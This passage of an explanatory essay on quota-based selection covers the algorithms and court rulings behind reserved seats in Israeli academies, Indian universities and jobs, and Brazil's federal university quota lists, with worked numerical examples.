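Citizens' assemblies are a hard case for such software. Their panels are drawn from volunteers and must meet overlapping quotas for age, sex, political affiliation and more, so even one valid panel can be hard to find. Yet a 2021 algorithm by Flanigan and colleagues, which Arnosti cites, uses integer programming to find many different valid panels, so that it can make the volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow. The random method of de Azevedo and Gölz also needs many such panels.

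Organisers could make the categories nested by setting quotas for combinations of attributes, but they often lack the data to do so, and such quotas can rule out good panels. Suppose a panel of four needs two women and two men, and two people over 40 and two under. The organisers could require one person from each of the four combinations of sex and age. If the only volunteers are younger women and older men, no panel meets that requirement, although two of each would satisfy the original quotas.

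Large intakes are easier for another reason. If 12 quotas can be met by admitting fractions of people, they can be met with at most 13 applicants split, by the same reasoning as in Chile. A university admitting 1,000 students can round these 13 up or down and miss its quotas by very little, but in an academy's class of 25 they could be half the class. It is also quick to check whether fractions of people can meet the quotas, and if they can't, no real class can.

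The academies' results are good, though they do not fully show how well the shortcut fills quotas. In 2018 the match filled 91% of the places, and 85% of the people it placed got their first choice. Gonczarowski and colleagues then looked for blocking pairs, each made up of a candidate and a programme that would both prefer the programme to take the candidate. They found ten, one of which existed only because of random tie-breaking. A simpler mechanism that makes every acceptance final immediately would have left 147.

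The other nine pairs all involved one programme, which had a minimum of 20 people from a certain kind of area and got 19. Each of the nine candidates came from such an area and ranked below the people the programme had admitted. Admitting any one of them would have met the minimum and removed all nine pairs. By 2020 the match placed 1,937 people and left five blocking pairs, compared with 53 before the final stages that repair them.

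These figures measure the match against each programme's preferences as the two-pass rule represents them (with the extra passes from 2019). They do not count the missed minimums that a better search could have met. Nearly all the programmes said they were satisfied with their classes, including the balance between groups, so serious misses were probably rare. The minimums were also fairly soft, and a programme that gets 19 people instead of 20 may not mind much.

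### Small classes and rejected applicants

No software can help when the quotas conflict, which happens easily in small groups. *Multi-Attribute Proportional Representation* (Lang and Skowron, 2015) gives the example of a department choosing a committee from ten people. For a committee of four, the department's targets round to two men and two women, one junior and three senior members, one local and three external members, and two members from research area A, one from B and one from C.

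No such committee exists. The only two people in area C are both junior, so one of them must be the single junior member. Both members from area A must then be senior. The pool has three senior people in area A, all men, and two of them are local, so choosing any two gives the committee two men and at least one local member. The member from area C must therefore be a woman, but the only woman in area C is also local, so the committee would have at least two local members instead of one. The department can meet all its rounded targets with a committee of three.

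Software would detect the conflict immediately, but the department would still have to decide which target to give up. Lang and Skowron suggest minimising either the total gap between the committee and its targets or the largest single gap, and the two measures can favour different committees. For four members, they name a committee with three men as the best by total gap, but replacing its junior man with the woman from area C lowers the total from 0.8 to 0.6 and misses only the target for local members. Finding the best compromise is NP-hard in general, though good approximate methods exist.

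Explaining a rejection is also harder with overlapping quotas than with bonus points or nested caps. In the visa lottery, an unsuccessful applicant could learn that their country or region was full and that everyone admitted from it had a better number. Arnosti argues that the explanation is still simple with the top-down method, because admitting the applicant would have meant breaking a quota or rejecting someone who ranked higher. But the applicant cannot check this without everyone else's data and the software. In the example with four minimums, the academy would have to tell its top-ranked candidate that no valid class includes them, even though they belong to two of the categories it is trying to fill.

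This was one reason Gonczarowski and colleagues did not use integer programming for the academies. Immediately after the match, many programmes demanded to know why they had not got a particular candidate. With the simpler rule, the designers could give one of three answers: the candidate had not ranked the programme, had got a place they preferred, or would have broken a cap.

Candidates still misunderstood the system at first. Some programmes told candidates that they were ranked "first", though they often shared that rank with many others. In a survey after the 2018 match, 10% of the candidates without a place said that their favourite programme had promised them one. Since 2019, programmes have been able to guarantee places to chosen candidates and tell them so in a standard message. They can do this because guaranteed places are exempt from the caps. Other candidates learn only that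 they are suitable and that their admission depends on numbers and quotas. Candidates' feedback improved markedly after the change.

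## India: reserved seats for caste, income, sex and disability

Like the Israeli academies, India's public universities and government employers set quotas for several attributes at once, but they divide them into two layers. They set seats aside by caste and for people with low incomes, and nobody can claim more than one of these set-asides. Each set-aside guarantees a minimum number of seats to people with disabilities and, in several states, to women. This makes most admission rounds easy to compute. Problems have come from points the rules left open, such as who may fill a guaranteed seat, how many guarantees one person can fill, and what happens to a seat when no eligible applicant is left. Courts have been settling these points since 1992. Under one ruling, which stood for 25 years, members of disadvantaged castes regularly lost seats to people with lower scores.

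### The two layers

National rules reserve 15% of seats for the Scheduled Castes (SC), whom higher castes historically treated as untouchable, and 7.5% for the Scheduled Tribes (ST). Other Backward Classes (OBC), a large group of disadvantaged castes, have 27%, and the economically weaker section (EWS) has 10%. The remaining 40.5% are open to everyone. People outside these four categories, known as the general category, can compete only for the open seats.

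The Supreme Court named these quotas vertical reservations in *Indra Sawhney v. Union of India* (1992) and ruled that they operate "over and above" the seats that members of each category win on score. They are therefore set-asides in which institutions fill the open seats first, then fill each category's seats from its remaining members. *The Over-and-Above Implementation of Reserve Policy in India* (Aygün and Turhan, 2023) proves that this is the only procedure that meets three legal principles. The top scorers must get the open seats, a higher scorer must never lose a seat to a lower scorer from the same category, and no reserved seat may stay empty while an eligible applicant wants it.

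Horizontal reservations cut across these categories. They are minimum guarantees, and most institutions follow the Supreme Court's recommendation to apply them separately within the open seats and within each reserved category. Only people with disabilities have a horizontal reservation nationwide. The share for women varies by state. *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary?* (Sönmez and Yenmez, 2019) lists 35% in Bihar, a third in Andhra Pradesh and Gujarat, and 30% in five other states.

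### A round with 20 seats

Suppose a college has 20 seats. Rounding the national percentages gives eight open seats, five for OBC, three for SC, two for ST and two for EWS. The college guarantees women three of the open seats, one OBC seat and one SC seat. It has 29 applicants:

| Category | Men's scores | Women's scores |
|---|---|---|
| General | 98, 96, 95, 93, 91, 90, 88 | 89, 73, 69 |
| OBC | 94, 86, 84, 80, 79, 77 | 85, 76 |
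| SC | 92, 75, 70 | 83, 71 |
| ST | 72, 66 | 68 |
| EWS | 87, 74 | 81 |

Under the present rules, the round goes as follows.

1. The college starts with the open seats. It gives the three guaranteed ones to the highest-scoring women from any category, who have 89, 85 and 83.
2. It fills the other five open seats by score, with the applicants who have 98, 96, 95, 94 and 93.
3. It turns to the OBC seats. The OBC applicants with 94 and 85 already have open seats. The remaining woman, with 76, fills the guarantee, and the men with 86, 84, 80 and 79 take the rest.
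4. The SC seats go to the woman with 71 and the men with 92 and 75. She would have got one without the guarantee.
5. The ST seats go to the applicants with 72 and 68, and the EWS seats to those with 87 and 81.

On score alone, men would have taken all eight open seats. Under the guarantee, the men who scored 92, 91 and 90 lose their open seats, although the man with 92 belongs to a Scheduled Caste (SC) and gets an SC seat instead. In the OBC seats, the guarantee admits the woman with 76 ahead of the man with 77.

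Because the OBC seats are a set-aside, seven OBC applicants get in altogether, five through OBC seats and two through open ones.

### The procedure of 1995

For 25 years, colleges and employers were supposed to fill the women's open seats differently. *Indra Sawhney* explained each layer separately but not how to combine them, which the Supreme Court explained in *Anil Kumar Gupta v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (1995). Under that ruling, an institution first filled the open seats by score, ignoring sex and disability. If too few women had got in, it replaced the lowest-scoring men with women from the general category only.

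In the example, the open seats first go to the men with 98, 96, 95, 94, 93, 92, 91 and 90. The three general category women, who have 89, 73 and 69, then replace the last three men. The OBC woman with 85 and the SC woman with 83 have to take seats reserved for their own categories.

| Seats | Present procedure | Procedure of 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight open | 98, 96, 95, 94, 93, 89, 85, 83 | 98, 96, 95, 94, 93, 89, 73, 69 |
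| Five OBC | 86, 84, 80, 79, 76 | 86, 85, 84, 80, 79 |
| Three SC | 92, 75, 71 | 92, 83, 75 |
| Two ST | 72, 68 | 72, 68 |
| Two EWS | 87, 81 | 87, 81 |

The OBC woman with 76 and the SC woman with 71 lose their seats, while general category women with 73 and 69 get in. A policy for disadvantaged castes thus leaves two of their members worse off than if they belonged to no such caste. Either could have won a seat by not declaring her caste and being counted as a general category woman.

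Sönmez and Yenmez identified both faults, that a lower scorer can win a seat over a higher scorer and that applicants can gain by hiding their caste. They also document that officials in parts of India exploited the second fault. Applicants need not declare their caste, but officials can often guess it from a surname or a diploma, and some used this to keep women from the reserved castes out of the women's open seats.

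In a larger invented example in *Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez 2023), women from the reserved category need 51 points to get in under the 1995 procedure, while women from the general category need only 30. Under the corrected procedure, women from the reserved category need 41 points and women from the general category need 50. Sönmez suspects that the judges went wrong because Indian lawyers use "general" and "open" interchangeably, which makes a seat open to everyone sound like a seat for the general category.

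Many judges rejected this result. In a 2013 Rajasthan case, a general category woman ranked 184th challenged the appointment of eight OBC women to women's open posts, although all eight ranked above her, the lowest at 125th. Her challenge was consistent with the 1995 procedure, but the state's High Court dismissed it. The high courts of Bombay, Uttarakhand and Gujarat took the same view as Rajasthan's, while those of Allahabad and Madhya Pradesh enforced the procedure. Sönmez and Yenmez found 2,067 cases on horizontal reservations in the Supreme Court and the high courts by June 2021. Their count excludes lower courts and includes disputes about other points, so it shows how contentious the subject is but not how many cases this fault caused.

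The Supreme Court settled the matter in December 2020 in *Saurav Yadav v. State of Uttar Pradesh*, rejecting the procedure and blaming it on a misreading of its 1995 judgment. Women from every category can now fill the women's open seats. A lower scorer may get a seat ahead of an eligible higher scorer only if this fills more of the guaranteed seats. The court also decided that someone who wins an open seat through a horizontal guarantee does not use up a seat reserved for their caste, so in the example the women who scored 85 and 83 leave room for those who scored 76 and 71.

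The court endorsed the five-step procedure above without making it compulsory. Sönmez and Yenmez prove, however, that no other procedure meets all the court's requirements when each person qualifies for at most one horizontal guarantee. They had proposed the procedure in March 2019, and the Gujarat High Court had devised an equivalent one in August 2020.

### A woman with a disability

*Saurav Yadav* did not settle what happens when one person qualifies for two guarantees. Suppose the college also guarantees one open seat to a person with a disability, and two applicants have a disability: the OBC woman with 85 and the general category man with 88. If she counts towards both guarantees, the result stays the same and the man with 88 is not admitted. If she can count towards only one, the college needs four people to fill its guaranteed seats instead of three. The women with 89, 85 and 83 take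 the women's seats, and the man with 88 takes the disability seat, which displaces the man with 93.

In *Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations* (2019, revised November 2026), Aygün and Turhan show that this trade-off is general. Any class that meets the guarantees when each person counts toward only one also meets them when each person counts toward all that apply. Counting people toward all of them therefore gives a college at least as many classes to choose from, and the best total score among those classes is at least as high. Counting each person toward only one requires the college to admit at least as many beneficiaries as there are guaranteed seats, provided enough eligible people apply, whereas the other rule can require fewer. The two rules can still produce the same class, since beneficiaries may win enough seats on score anyway.

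Indian law lets each institution decide whether someone who belongs to several groups counts towards one guarantee or all of them, but the state of Odisha requires institutions to count people towards all. Sönmez and Yenmez found no clear case of this rule in their own search. They recommend counting each person towards only one guarantee, partly because many institutions already announce a number of seats for each pair of categories, such as "SC, women" or "open, disability", which seems to mean that each seat will go to a different person. But these announcements are weak evidence of what legislators intended, and a state that cares more about scores could reasonably choose to count people towards every guarantee.

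If people fill only one guarantee each, the college must also decide which one. Sönmez gives an example with three seats, one guaranteed to a woman and one to a person with a disability:

| Score | Applicant |
|---|---|
| 100 | Woman with a disability |
| 90 | Man without a disability |
| 80 | Woman without a disability |
| 70 | Man with a disability |

If the college fills the women's seat first, the top applicant takes it. The disability seat then goes to the man with 70, the last seat goes to the man with 90, and the woman with 80 is left out. If the college fills the disability seat first, the top applicant takes it, the women's seat goes to the woman with 80, and the man with 70 is left out. Both classes meet both guarantees, so there is no good reason to prefer the one with the lower score. Always filling the disability seat first would not solve the problem, because that order would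 give the worse class if the woman with 80 and the man with 70 swapped scores.

A fixed order can even leave a guarantee unmet needlessly. If there are only two seats and the man with 70 is not among the applicants, a college that fills the women's seat first gives it to the top applicant, and nobody else qualifies for the disability seat. That seat goes to the man with 90, although the top applicant could have taken the disability seat and the other woman the women's seat.

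Sönmez and Yenmez propose waiting until the end to fix which guaranteed seat each person takes. The college goes down the ranking and takes each person who allows it to fill one more guaranteed seat, moving people it has already taken from one guarantee to another if necessary. Then it fills the remaining seats by score. A computer can do this quickly, but a rejected applicant would find it harder to make the case for a different assignment. In the first version of the example, the woman with 80 could object to losing to a man with 70, but she would have to know that a third person has a disability and argue that this person should occupy a different seat. Sönmez thinks the 2020 judgment supports such a complaint but admits that this is not clear-cut.

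Counting people towards every guarantee avoids this problem but creates others. For two groups, *Affirmative Action with Overlapping Reserves* (Sönmez and Yenmez, 2019) describes all the rules that fill as many guaranteed seats as possible, leave no seat empty and give no applicant a justified complaint. One of these rules is best for people who belong to both groups or neither, and another is best for people in exactly one. The four-seat example at the start had two possible classes of this kind, one with the pupil who had both attributes and one without.

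When several institutions compete for the same applicants, counting each person towards every guarantee they qualify for can make a stable assignment impossible. An assignment is stable if no applicant and institution would both want to abandon it for each other. Aygün and Turhan prove that if two groups overlap and neither contains the other, as with women and people with disabilities, there are cases with just two institutions in which no stable assignment exists. The proof shows only that such cases exist, and the Israeli match, which also counts people towards every category, ended with very few applicants and institutions that would have preferred each other to their assignments.

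### New categories

Parliament added a category for the economically weaker section (EWS) in 2019 through a constitutional amendment. It covers people with an annual income below 800,000 rupees, but not members of the Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes or Other Backward Classes, however poor they are. Sönmez calls this exclusion highly controversial, but it keeps the vertical categories separate. If poor Scheduled Caste applicants could also claim EWS seats, the result could depend on which kind of seat a college filled first, and a new rule would have to set the order.

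The exclusion also required a new kind of proof. An applicant can decline the benefits of an SC or OBC category by not mentioning it, but an EWS applicant has to show that they belong to neither. The Supreme Court upheld the amendment by three votes to two in *Janhit Abhiyan v. Union of India* (2022).

Some Scheduled Castes (SCs) are much better off than others and can win most of the seats reserved for SC applicants. In *E. V. Chinnaiah v. State of Andhra Pradesh* (2004), the Supreme Court barred states from dividing the SCs into sub-groups with their own shares of seats. It reversed this in *State of Punjab v. Davinder Singh* (2024), by six votes to one. The sub-groups are nested within the SC category, so a college can still fill the seats quickly. A state that creates sub-groups must decide whether seats a sub-group cannot fill go to other SC applicants.

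India's 2016 disability law also sets quotas within a quota. It reserves 4% of government jobs for people with disabilities, including 1% for people who are blind or have low vision and 1% for people who are deaf or hard of hearing. Tamil Nadu's public service commission similarly reserves posts for poor widows within the women's reservation.

When one guarantee is nested inside another, the counting rule can change the size of the quota. Suppose four of 100 posts are reserved for people with disabilities, including one for a blind person. If a blind person counts towards both guarantees, four beneficiaries are enough. If they count only towards the guarantee for blindness, the employer needs four other people with disabilities, or five in all. Including the guarantee for deaf people would raise the total to six. Aygün and Turhan argue that the law places the 1% for blind people within the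 4% for people with disabilities, so counting each person towards only one guarantee turns part of the quota into an addition to it. This argument is convincing for nested guarantees, but it does not apply to those for women and people with disabilities, since neither is part of the other.

Aygün and Turhan prove that when guarantees are nested, filling the smallest groups' guaranteed seats first selects a class whose best student, second-best student and so on each rank at least as high as their counterparts in any other class that meets the guarantees. When the procedure is used in a central match, the outcome is always stable and applicants gain nothing by misreporting their preferences.

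### Seats that nobody eligible can fill

Unfilled SC and ST seats stay empty, as do unfilled OBC posts in government employment. Unfilled OBC seats at public universities go to other applicants. An unfilled seat in a horizontal guarantee goes to another applicant eligible for the same vertical category, so an SC applicant without a disability can take an unfilled seat guaranteed to an SC applicant with a disability.

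The rule for university seats took three years to settle. In *Ashoka Kumar Thakur v. Union of India* (2008), the Supreme Court upheld the 27% quota for OBC applicants in central institutions, and one judge suggested that unfilled seats should revert to the general category. The judgment also contained a proposal to protect standards by keeping the OBC cutoff no more than 10 marks out of 100 below the general category's. A later order set the difference at 10%, but neither the judgment nor the order made clear what "cutoff" meant.

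Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi took it to mean the mark of the last person who won an open seat. *Reconciling Affirmative Action and Merit in India* (Aygün and Turhan 2021, revised December 2026) shows what can happen under this reading. Suppose a college has one open seat and two OBC seats, and the permitted gap is 10 points. A general category applicant with 90 takes the open seat, and OBC applicants with 85 and 84 take the others. If a general category applicant with 100 also applies, that applicant wins the open seat and the OBC minimum rises from 80 to 90. Neither OBC applicant then qualifies, so both OBC seats open to everyone and go to the applicants with 90 and 85. The applicant with 84 loses an OBC seat because someone who was not eligible for it applied with a higher mark.

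The problem is worse if the open cutoff includes converted seats, because there may then be no assignment that satisfies all the rules. Suppose there is one open seat and one OBC seat, with general category applicants at 100 and 90 and an OBC applicant at 89. If the open seat goes to the applicant with 100, the OBC applicant is 11 points below the open cutoff and cannot have the OBC seat. But if the college converts that seat and gives it to the applicant with 90, the open cutoff falls to 90 and the OBC applicant qualifies for the seat.

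Bonus points do not reliably enforce the limit either. In an early draft, Sönmez and his colleague Utku Ünver read the 2008 judgment as giving OBC applicants 10 extra points when they compete for OBC seats, which were also open to other applicants. Aygün and Turhan (2023), in *Inconsistency of Score-Elevated Reserve Policy for Indian Affirmative Action*, reply with an example in which a general category applicant with 100 points takes the only open seat. An OBC applicant with 89 rises to 99 and beats a general category applicant with 98 to the OBC seat, so the gap between the two cutoffs is 11 points, more than the 10 allowed. The bonus limits how far the OBC applicant can score below the person they displace, but the judgment limited how far they could score below the last person admitted to an open seat.

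The court resolved the problem in *P. V. Indiresan v. Union of India* (2011). It called the university's method "arbitrary and discriminatory" and ruled that the cutoff is the minimum qualifying mark an institution announces in advance. An institution must offer the OBC seats to every OBC applicant who reaches the OBC minimum before converting any remaining seats. The Delhi High Court confirmed in May 2026 that other applicants may fill them.

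The 2011 ruling favours OBC applicants considerably at the Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's most selective engineering colleges. In 2025, their entrance exam required 74 marks out of 360 for the general ranking and 66 for the OBC one. Most programmes fill up at much higher marks, so a minimum set 10% below the last successful open mark would exclude many more OBC applicants. Aygün and Turhan prove that, in such cases, the university's old method admits a class that, ranked by score, has scores at least as high at every position. The ruling therefore results in more OBC students and somewhat lower scores. If colleges fill the converted seats last, both methods fill the same number of seats.

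The ruling did not specify when in the processing order colleges should fill the converted seats. Aygün and Turhan give an example with seven seats: three open, two for OBC, one for SC and one for ST. The general category applicants have scores of 100, 99, 98 and 96, the SC applicants have 97 and 83, the only ST applicant has 84, and the only OBC applicant has 85. With one OBC applicant for two OBC seats, one OBC seat remains.

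If the college fills that seat last, it goes to the general category applicant with 96. If it adds the seat to the open ones and starts again, the SC applicant with 97 moves up to an open seat, and the applicant with 83 takes the SC seat. The other applicants admitted are the same in both cases.

Aygün and Turhan prove that filling converted seats last always gives the best class by score, and they recommend it. In their example, this takes a seat from an SC applicant, so whether a university should follow them depends on how much it cares about scores. Officials in engineering admissions also wanted the open cutoff to stay above those of the reserved categories, and filling converted seats last can prevent that. In the example, the open cutoff falls to 96, while the applicant in the SC seat has a score of 97.

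### Many colleges at once

About 1.3 million applicants compete for 34,000 places at India's technical universities, according to Aygün and Turhan's *How to De-reserve Reserves* (2021). Since a 2015 reform, a central match has assigned these places by deferred acceptance, as in New York, and each programme fills its open seats before its reserved ones. When the match ends, the system converts unfilled seats reserved for Other Backward Classes (OBC) into open seats and reruns the match for all applicants. It repeats this until no OBC seat is empty.

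Aygün and Turhan found that this method can give applicants worse places than necessary and can reward those who misreport their preferences or hide their category. They propose that each programme convert its own unfilled seats every time it chooses among applicants, so that the match has to run only once. They prove that this never leaves an applicant worse off than repeated matching does, and that applicants can do no better than report their preferences and category truthfully.

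Elsewhere, institutions have often used a simpler method that led to contradictory court rulings. They first assign open seats by score, then reserved seats. An OBC applicant may win an open seat at one college and an OBC seat at a college they prefer. When they take the OBC seat, the open seat becomes vacant. In a 2010 case about government jobs, the Supreme Court gave such vacancies to general category candidates. In a 2018 case about medical colleges, it gave them to the category of the person who had moved. Sönmez points out that the highest scorer with a claim to the vacancy may come from any category, so under either ruling the person who should get the seat can be passed over. Deferred acceptance avoids the problem because no assignment is final until all the moves are over.

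Applicants in these systems can rank colleges but not types of seat. Some prefer an open seat because they fear stigma, while others prefer a reserved one because it can bring a scholarship or lower fees. Aygün and Turhan cite a study that found that OBC members from sub-castes with higher standing in their villages were less likely to apply for reserved places, even at the same level of wealth. An OBC applicant who prefers an open seat at their second-choice college to an OBC seat at their first choice cannot state that preference. They can only hide their category, which rules out reserved seats at every college on their list.

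## Brazil: a separate list of seats for each combination of attributes

Brazil's federal universities reserve seats by schooling, income, race and disability. They split the reserved seats into separate lists for combinations of these attributes, whereas India layers its quotas. Each list admits its own top scorers. This method is easy to compute and secures seats for people with several disadvantages. For the first decade, though, applicants had to choose one list, and the list for people with more disadvantages sometimes had the higher cutoff, so some applicants could have won a place by hiding a disadvantage. New rules in 2023 largely removed this incentive.

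### A course with 40 seats

Brazil's public universities are free, and they used to take a large share of their students from private schools. In 2001, about three quarters of people entering higher education of any kind came from the richest fifth of the population (Miranda, Torres and Golgher, *Sisu e Lei de Cotas*, 2024).

The quota law, Presidência da República's *Lei nº 12.711, de 29 de agosto de 2012* (2012), requires federal universities to reserve at least half the seats in every course for pupils who did all their secondary schooling in public schools. Half of those reserved seats go to pupils whose family income per person is at most 1.5 times the minimum wage. The share of reserved seats for people who describe themselves as Black, brown (*pardo*, or mixed-race) or Indigenous must at least match their share of the state's population in the last census.

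The education ministry turned these rules into lists. In a state where half the population is Black, brown or Indigenous, a course with 40 seats divides them like this:

- 40 seats
  - 20 open seats
  - 20 seats for pupils from public schools
    - 10 for pupils with low family incomes
      - 5 for Black, brown or Indigenous pupils
      - 5 for other pupils
    - 10 with no income condition
      - 5 for Black, brown or Indigenous pupils
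      - 5 for other pupils

That makes four reserved lists of five seats each, plus the open seats. In 2013, the first year, universities could start by reserving a quarter of the required seats, which in this course is about five seats across the four lists. The quotas reached full size in 2016.

A 2016 amendment added people with disabilities to the quotas, again in proportion to their share of the state's population, and universities began to apply it in 2018. Applicants could combine disability with race and income, so the four reserved lists became eight. If 8% of the state's population has a disability, their share of a list of five seats is 0.4 seats. When this is rounded up to one, four lists have four seats each and four have only one, so the cutoff on each of those is a single person's score.

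Each seat belongs to only one list, so a university does not need the software that overlapping quotas may require. Arnosti names this simplicity as the method's main advantage. The method also reserves seats specifically for low-income Black pupils, which separate quotas for race and income would not do.

### How a second disadvantage could cost a place

Applicants to most federal courses use Sisu, a central system that matches them to courses based on their scores in a national exam. Until 2023, they had to choose one list of seats for each course they applied to. They needed documents to prove their income and schooling, but they could always choose not to report a disadvantage.

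*College Admission with Multidimensional Privileges* (Aygün and Bó, 2020) shows how this could go wrong. The example below uses the paper's applicants with invented scores. A course has eight seats, four open and one on each of the four original reserved lists. All the applicants claim every disadvantage they have.

| Score | Public school | Low income | Black, brown or Indigenous | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
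| 760, 750, 740, 730 | No | No | No | Open seats |
| 720 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reserved seat |
| 710 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rejected |
| 690 | Yes | Yes | No | Reserved seat |
| 680 | Yes | No | Yes | Reserved seat |
| 670 | Yes | No | No | Reserved seat |

The applicant who scored 710 loses to three people with lower scores and fewer disadvantages. She could have gotten a seat by hiding her race, because she would then have ranked ahead of the applicant with 690 on the low-income list. She could also have gotten one by hiding her low income, or by hiding both.

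An applicant's best choice depends on what other applicants claim. If the applicants with 720 and 710 both hid their race, they would compete again on the low-income list, and the one with 710 would still lose. Sisu published provisional cutoffs while applications were open and let applicants change their choices until the deadline, so an applicant who followed the cutoffs closely could switch to a list with a lower one.

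The method works well only if people with more disadvantages have lower scores. Aygün and Bó prove that it treats all applicants fairly if the best applicant who just misses out on each list scores below everyone with fewer disadvantages. In an article by the American Economic Association, Bó advises designers "to be careful about the assumptions that you're making". A group's lower average score doesn't guarantee that its sixth-best applicant for five seats will meet this condition, though the assumption seems natural here, since the law exists because these groups have lower scores on average.

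### How often the cutoffs were reversed

Aygün and Bó examined the cutoffs for all 3,187 federal courses that used the method in Sisu in 2013. Their table shows that in 1,730 courses, or 54%, at least one list had a higher cutoff than another list that required fewer disadvantages, although their abstract gives the figure as 49%.

In the most common reversal, found in 935 courses, the low-income list for Black, brown or Indigenous pupils had a higher cutoff than the other list for these pupils. The average gap for each kind of reversal was between 9 and 15 points, which is large enough to matter because the cutoffs for any one kind of list mostly fell within a range of about 150 points.

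The table shows what applicants to four courses at UNIFESP, a federal university in São Paulo, faced. All the columns except the last are for pupils from public schools.

| Course | Low income and Black, brown or Indigenous | Low income only | Black, brown or Indigenous only | Neither | Open seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 652.8 | 671.5 | 657.7 | 688.2 | 675.9 |
| History | 684.3 | 667.9 | 669.7 | 678.3 | 685.8 |
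| Economics | 682.8 | 732.7 | 696.2 | 719.5 | 719.3 |
| Pharmacy | 681.6 | 679.8 | 673.9 | 703.7 | 704.9 |

For admission to history, a low-income Black pupil with 680 points missed the cutoff on the list that matched all her disadvantages, but would have met the cutoff on any of the other three reserved lists. For economics, a low-income white pupil from a public school needed over 13 points more than an applicant for an open seat.

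These reversals do not prove that anyone lost a place unfairly, because Aygün and Bó had no scores for rejected applicants and could not check whether anyone fell between the two cutoffs. Someone probably did in many courses, since Sisu had almost 14 candidates for every seat. The history course had 71 candidates per seat on its list for the most disadvantaged applicants and 19 per open seat.

Some of the reversals must also come from the small size of the lists in 2013, when one unusually strong applicant could set a cutoff. The problem may not have shrunk much since then, although Aygün and Bó expected it to as the quotas grew to half the seats. A document from Senado Federal, Brazil's senate, cites a newspaper report that quota applicants faced higher cutoffs than others in 25% of Sisu courses. In the 2013 data, a reserved list had a higher cutoff than the open seats in at most 22% of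 courses, though the newspaper may have counted differently.

The way the ministry divided the seats is probably part of the cause. It applied the same racial share to the low-income seats and to the rest, as if race and income were unrelated. It also based the shares on the population rather than on the applicants. If a course attracts many low-income Black applicants, their list still has the same number of seats, and its cutoff rises. Aygün and Bó point out that this would happen if poorer pupils liked some courses more than richer pupils did.

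However, basing the lists on applicants would not rule out reversals. If a university admitted the same share of applicants from every combination, a more disadvantaged group that scored higher would still face a higher cutoff.

### Letting people compete on several lists

Aygün and Bó propose that each reserved seat should go to the highest scorer who has every disadvantage the seat requires. A low-income Black pupil from a public school could then compete for all four kinds of reserved seat as well as the open ones.

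If the course in the example fills its most specific list first, the applicant with 720 takes the seat for low-income Black, brown or Indigenous pupils, and the applicant with 710 takes the low-income seat. The seat for Black, brown or Indigenous pupils of any income goes to the applicant with 680, and the remaining public school seat goes to the applicant with 690. Only the applicant with 670 gets no seat, and that applicant has the lowest score and fewer disadvantages than anyone else from a public school.

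Claiming another disadvantage can now only help, since it adds lists to compete on without removing any. A rejected applicant can lose only to people who scored higher or who have a disadvantage that the applicant did not claim. Aygün and Bó also prove that the same holds in a central match for many courses, where applicants can do no better than state their true preferences and claim every disadvantage they can.

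The drawback is that a list's seats may no longer go to applicants with the exact combination it names. In the example, one seat was meant for a public-school pupil with no other disadvantage, but no such pupil gets in. Aygün and Bó prove that if applicants with more disadvantages sometimes outscore those with fewer, and enough people apply, no method can always both respect scores in this way and fill every list with its exact combination.

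This does not seem to be a serious loss. The law requires at least four students from public schools, two from low-income families and two from the racial category, and the new class has four, three and three. The exact combinations came from how the ministry carried out the law.

### The 2023 revision

Bó and Adriano Senkevics took the problem to policymakers in *Proposal to change the rules for the occupation of quotas* (Bó and Senkevics, January 2023). According to the senate document, which cites their proposal, quota applicants who scored high enough for an open seat were losing out simply because they had chosen the quotas.

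Congress revised the law that November. Presidência da República's *Lei nº 14.723, de 13 de novembro de 2023* (2023) made these main changes:

| | Before | Since the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Income limit per family member | 1.5 minimum wages | 1 minimum wage |
| Groups with a share based on population | Black, brown and Indigenous people, people with disabilities | The same groups and quilombolas |
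| Open seats | The law set no order | Quota applicants compete for these first |
| Reserved seats left empty | Go to other pupils from public schools | Go first to the groups with population shares, then to other pupils from public schools |
| Review of the policy | Once, after ten years | Every ten years, with a yearly report |

Quilombolas belong to communities with roots in the resistance to slavery. (A further amendment in 2024 made pupils from some rural community schools eligible alongside those from public schools.)

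The lower income limit reserves the same number of seats for fewer people. Applicants with incomes between 1 and 1.5 minimum wages no longer qualify for the low-income lists and have to compete on the lists without an income condition.

Brazil now considers quota applicants for open seats first, which brings its system closer to India's set-asides. According to a government booklet on gov.br, quota applicants previously competed only for reserved seats, even if they scored high enough for an open one. Sisu's waiting list was an exception, since it already gave open seats to quota applicants who scored high enough.

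This change alone would have solved only part of the problem. In the example, the applicant with 710 is below the open cutoff of 730, so considering her for the open seats first makes no difference. In about three quarters of the reversals that Aygün and Bó counted, both lists were reserved, and the law has no rule for how applicants should move between reserved lists.

Three days later, the Ministério da Educação's *Portaria nº 2.027, de 16 de novembro de 2023* (2023) settled this. An applicant who misses the open seats now goes through the reserved lists that fit their profile, from least to most specific. The lists without an income condition come first, and the low-income list for Black, brown and Indigenous pupils comes last. This is very close to Aygün and Bó's remedy, with a fixed processing order.

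The order has consequences of its own. Add one more low-income Black applicant to the example, with a score of 640. Under the ministry's order, and leaving out the newer lists, the reserved seats fill up as follows:

1. The general public school seat goes to the applicant with 720.
2. The racial seat without an income condition goes to the applicant with 710.
3. The low-income seat goes to the applicant with 690.
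4. The seat for low-income Black, brown or Indigenous pupils goes to the applicant with 640.

If the course starts with the most specific list instead, the new applicant gets nothing and the last place goes to the applicant who scored 680, who is Black but not poor. The ministry's order therefore favours people with several disadvantages, but somewhat lowers the scores of those admitted. Aygün and Bó left the order to policymakers. Arnosti objects that none of their solutions is certain to admit the highest-scoring class, although other methods can, but a government that wants to reach the poorest Black pupils might well prefer the ministry's order.

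The ordinance also contains new formulas for the size of each list. Take the course of 40 seats again, in a state where 50% of people are Black, brown or Indigenous, 0.5% are quilombolas and 8% have a disability. The 20 reserved seats become:

| Pupils from public schools | Low income | No income condition |
|---|---|---|
| Black, brown or Indigenous | 5 | 5 |
| Quilombola | 1 | 0 |
| With a disability | 1 | 1 |
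| Others | 3 | 4 |

Three of these lists have a single seat. The low-income quilombola list's proportional share is only a twentieth of a seat, but the ministry rounds fractions up and guarantees one seat to every list except the quilombola list without an income condition. Quilombolas therefore get 2.5% of the course's seats although they are 0.5% of the population, which leaves fewer seats for "others". Since seven lists are guaranteed a seat, half the places in a course with fewer than 14 seats are not enough for all of them.

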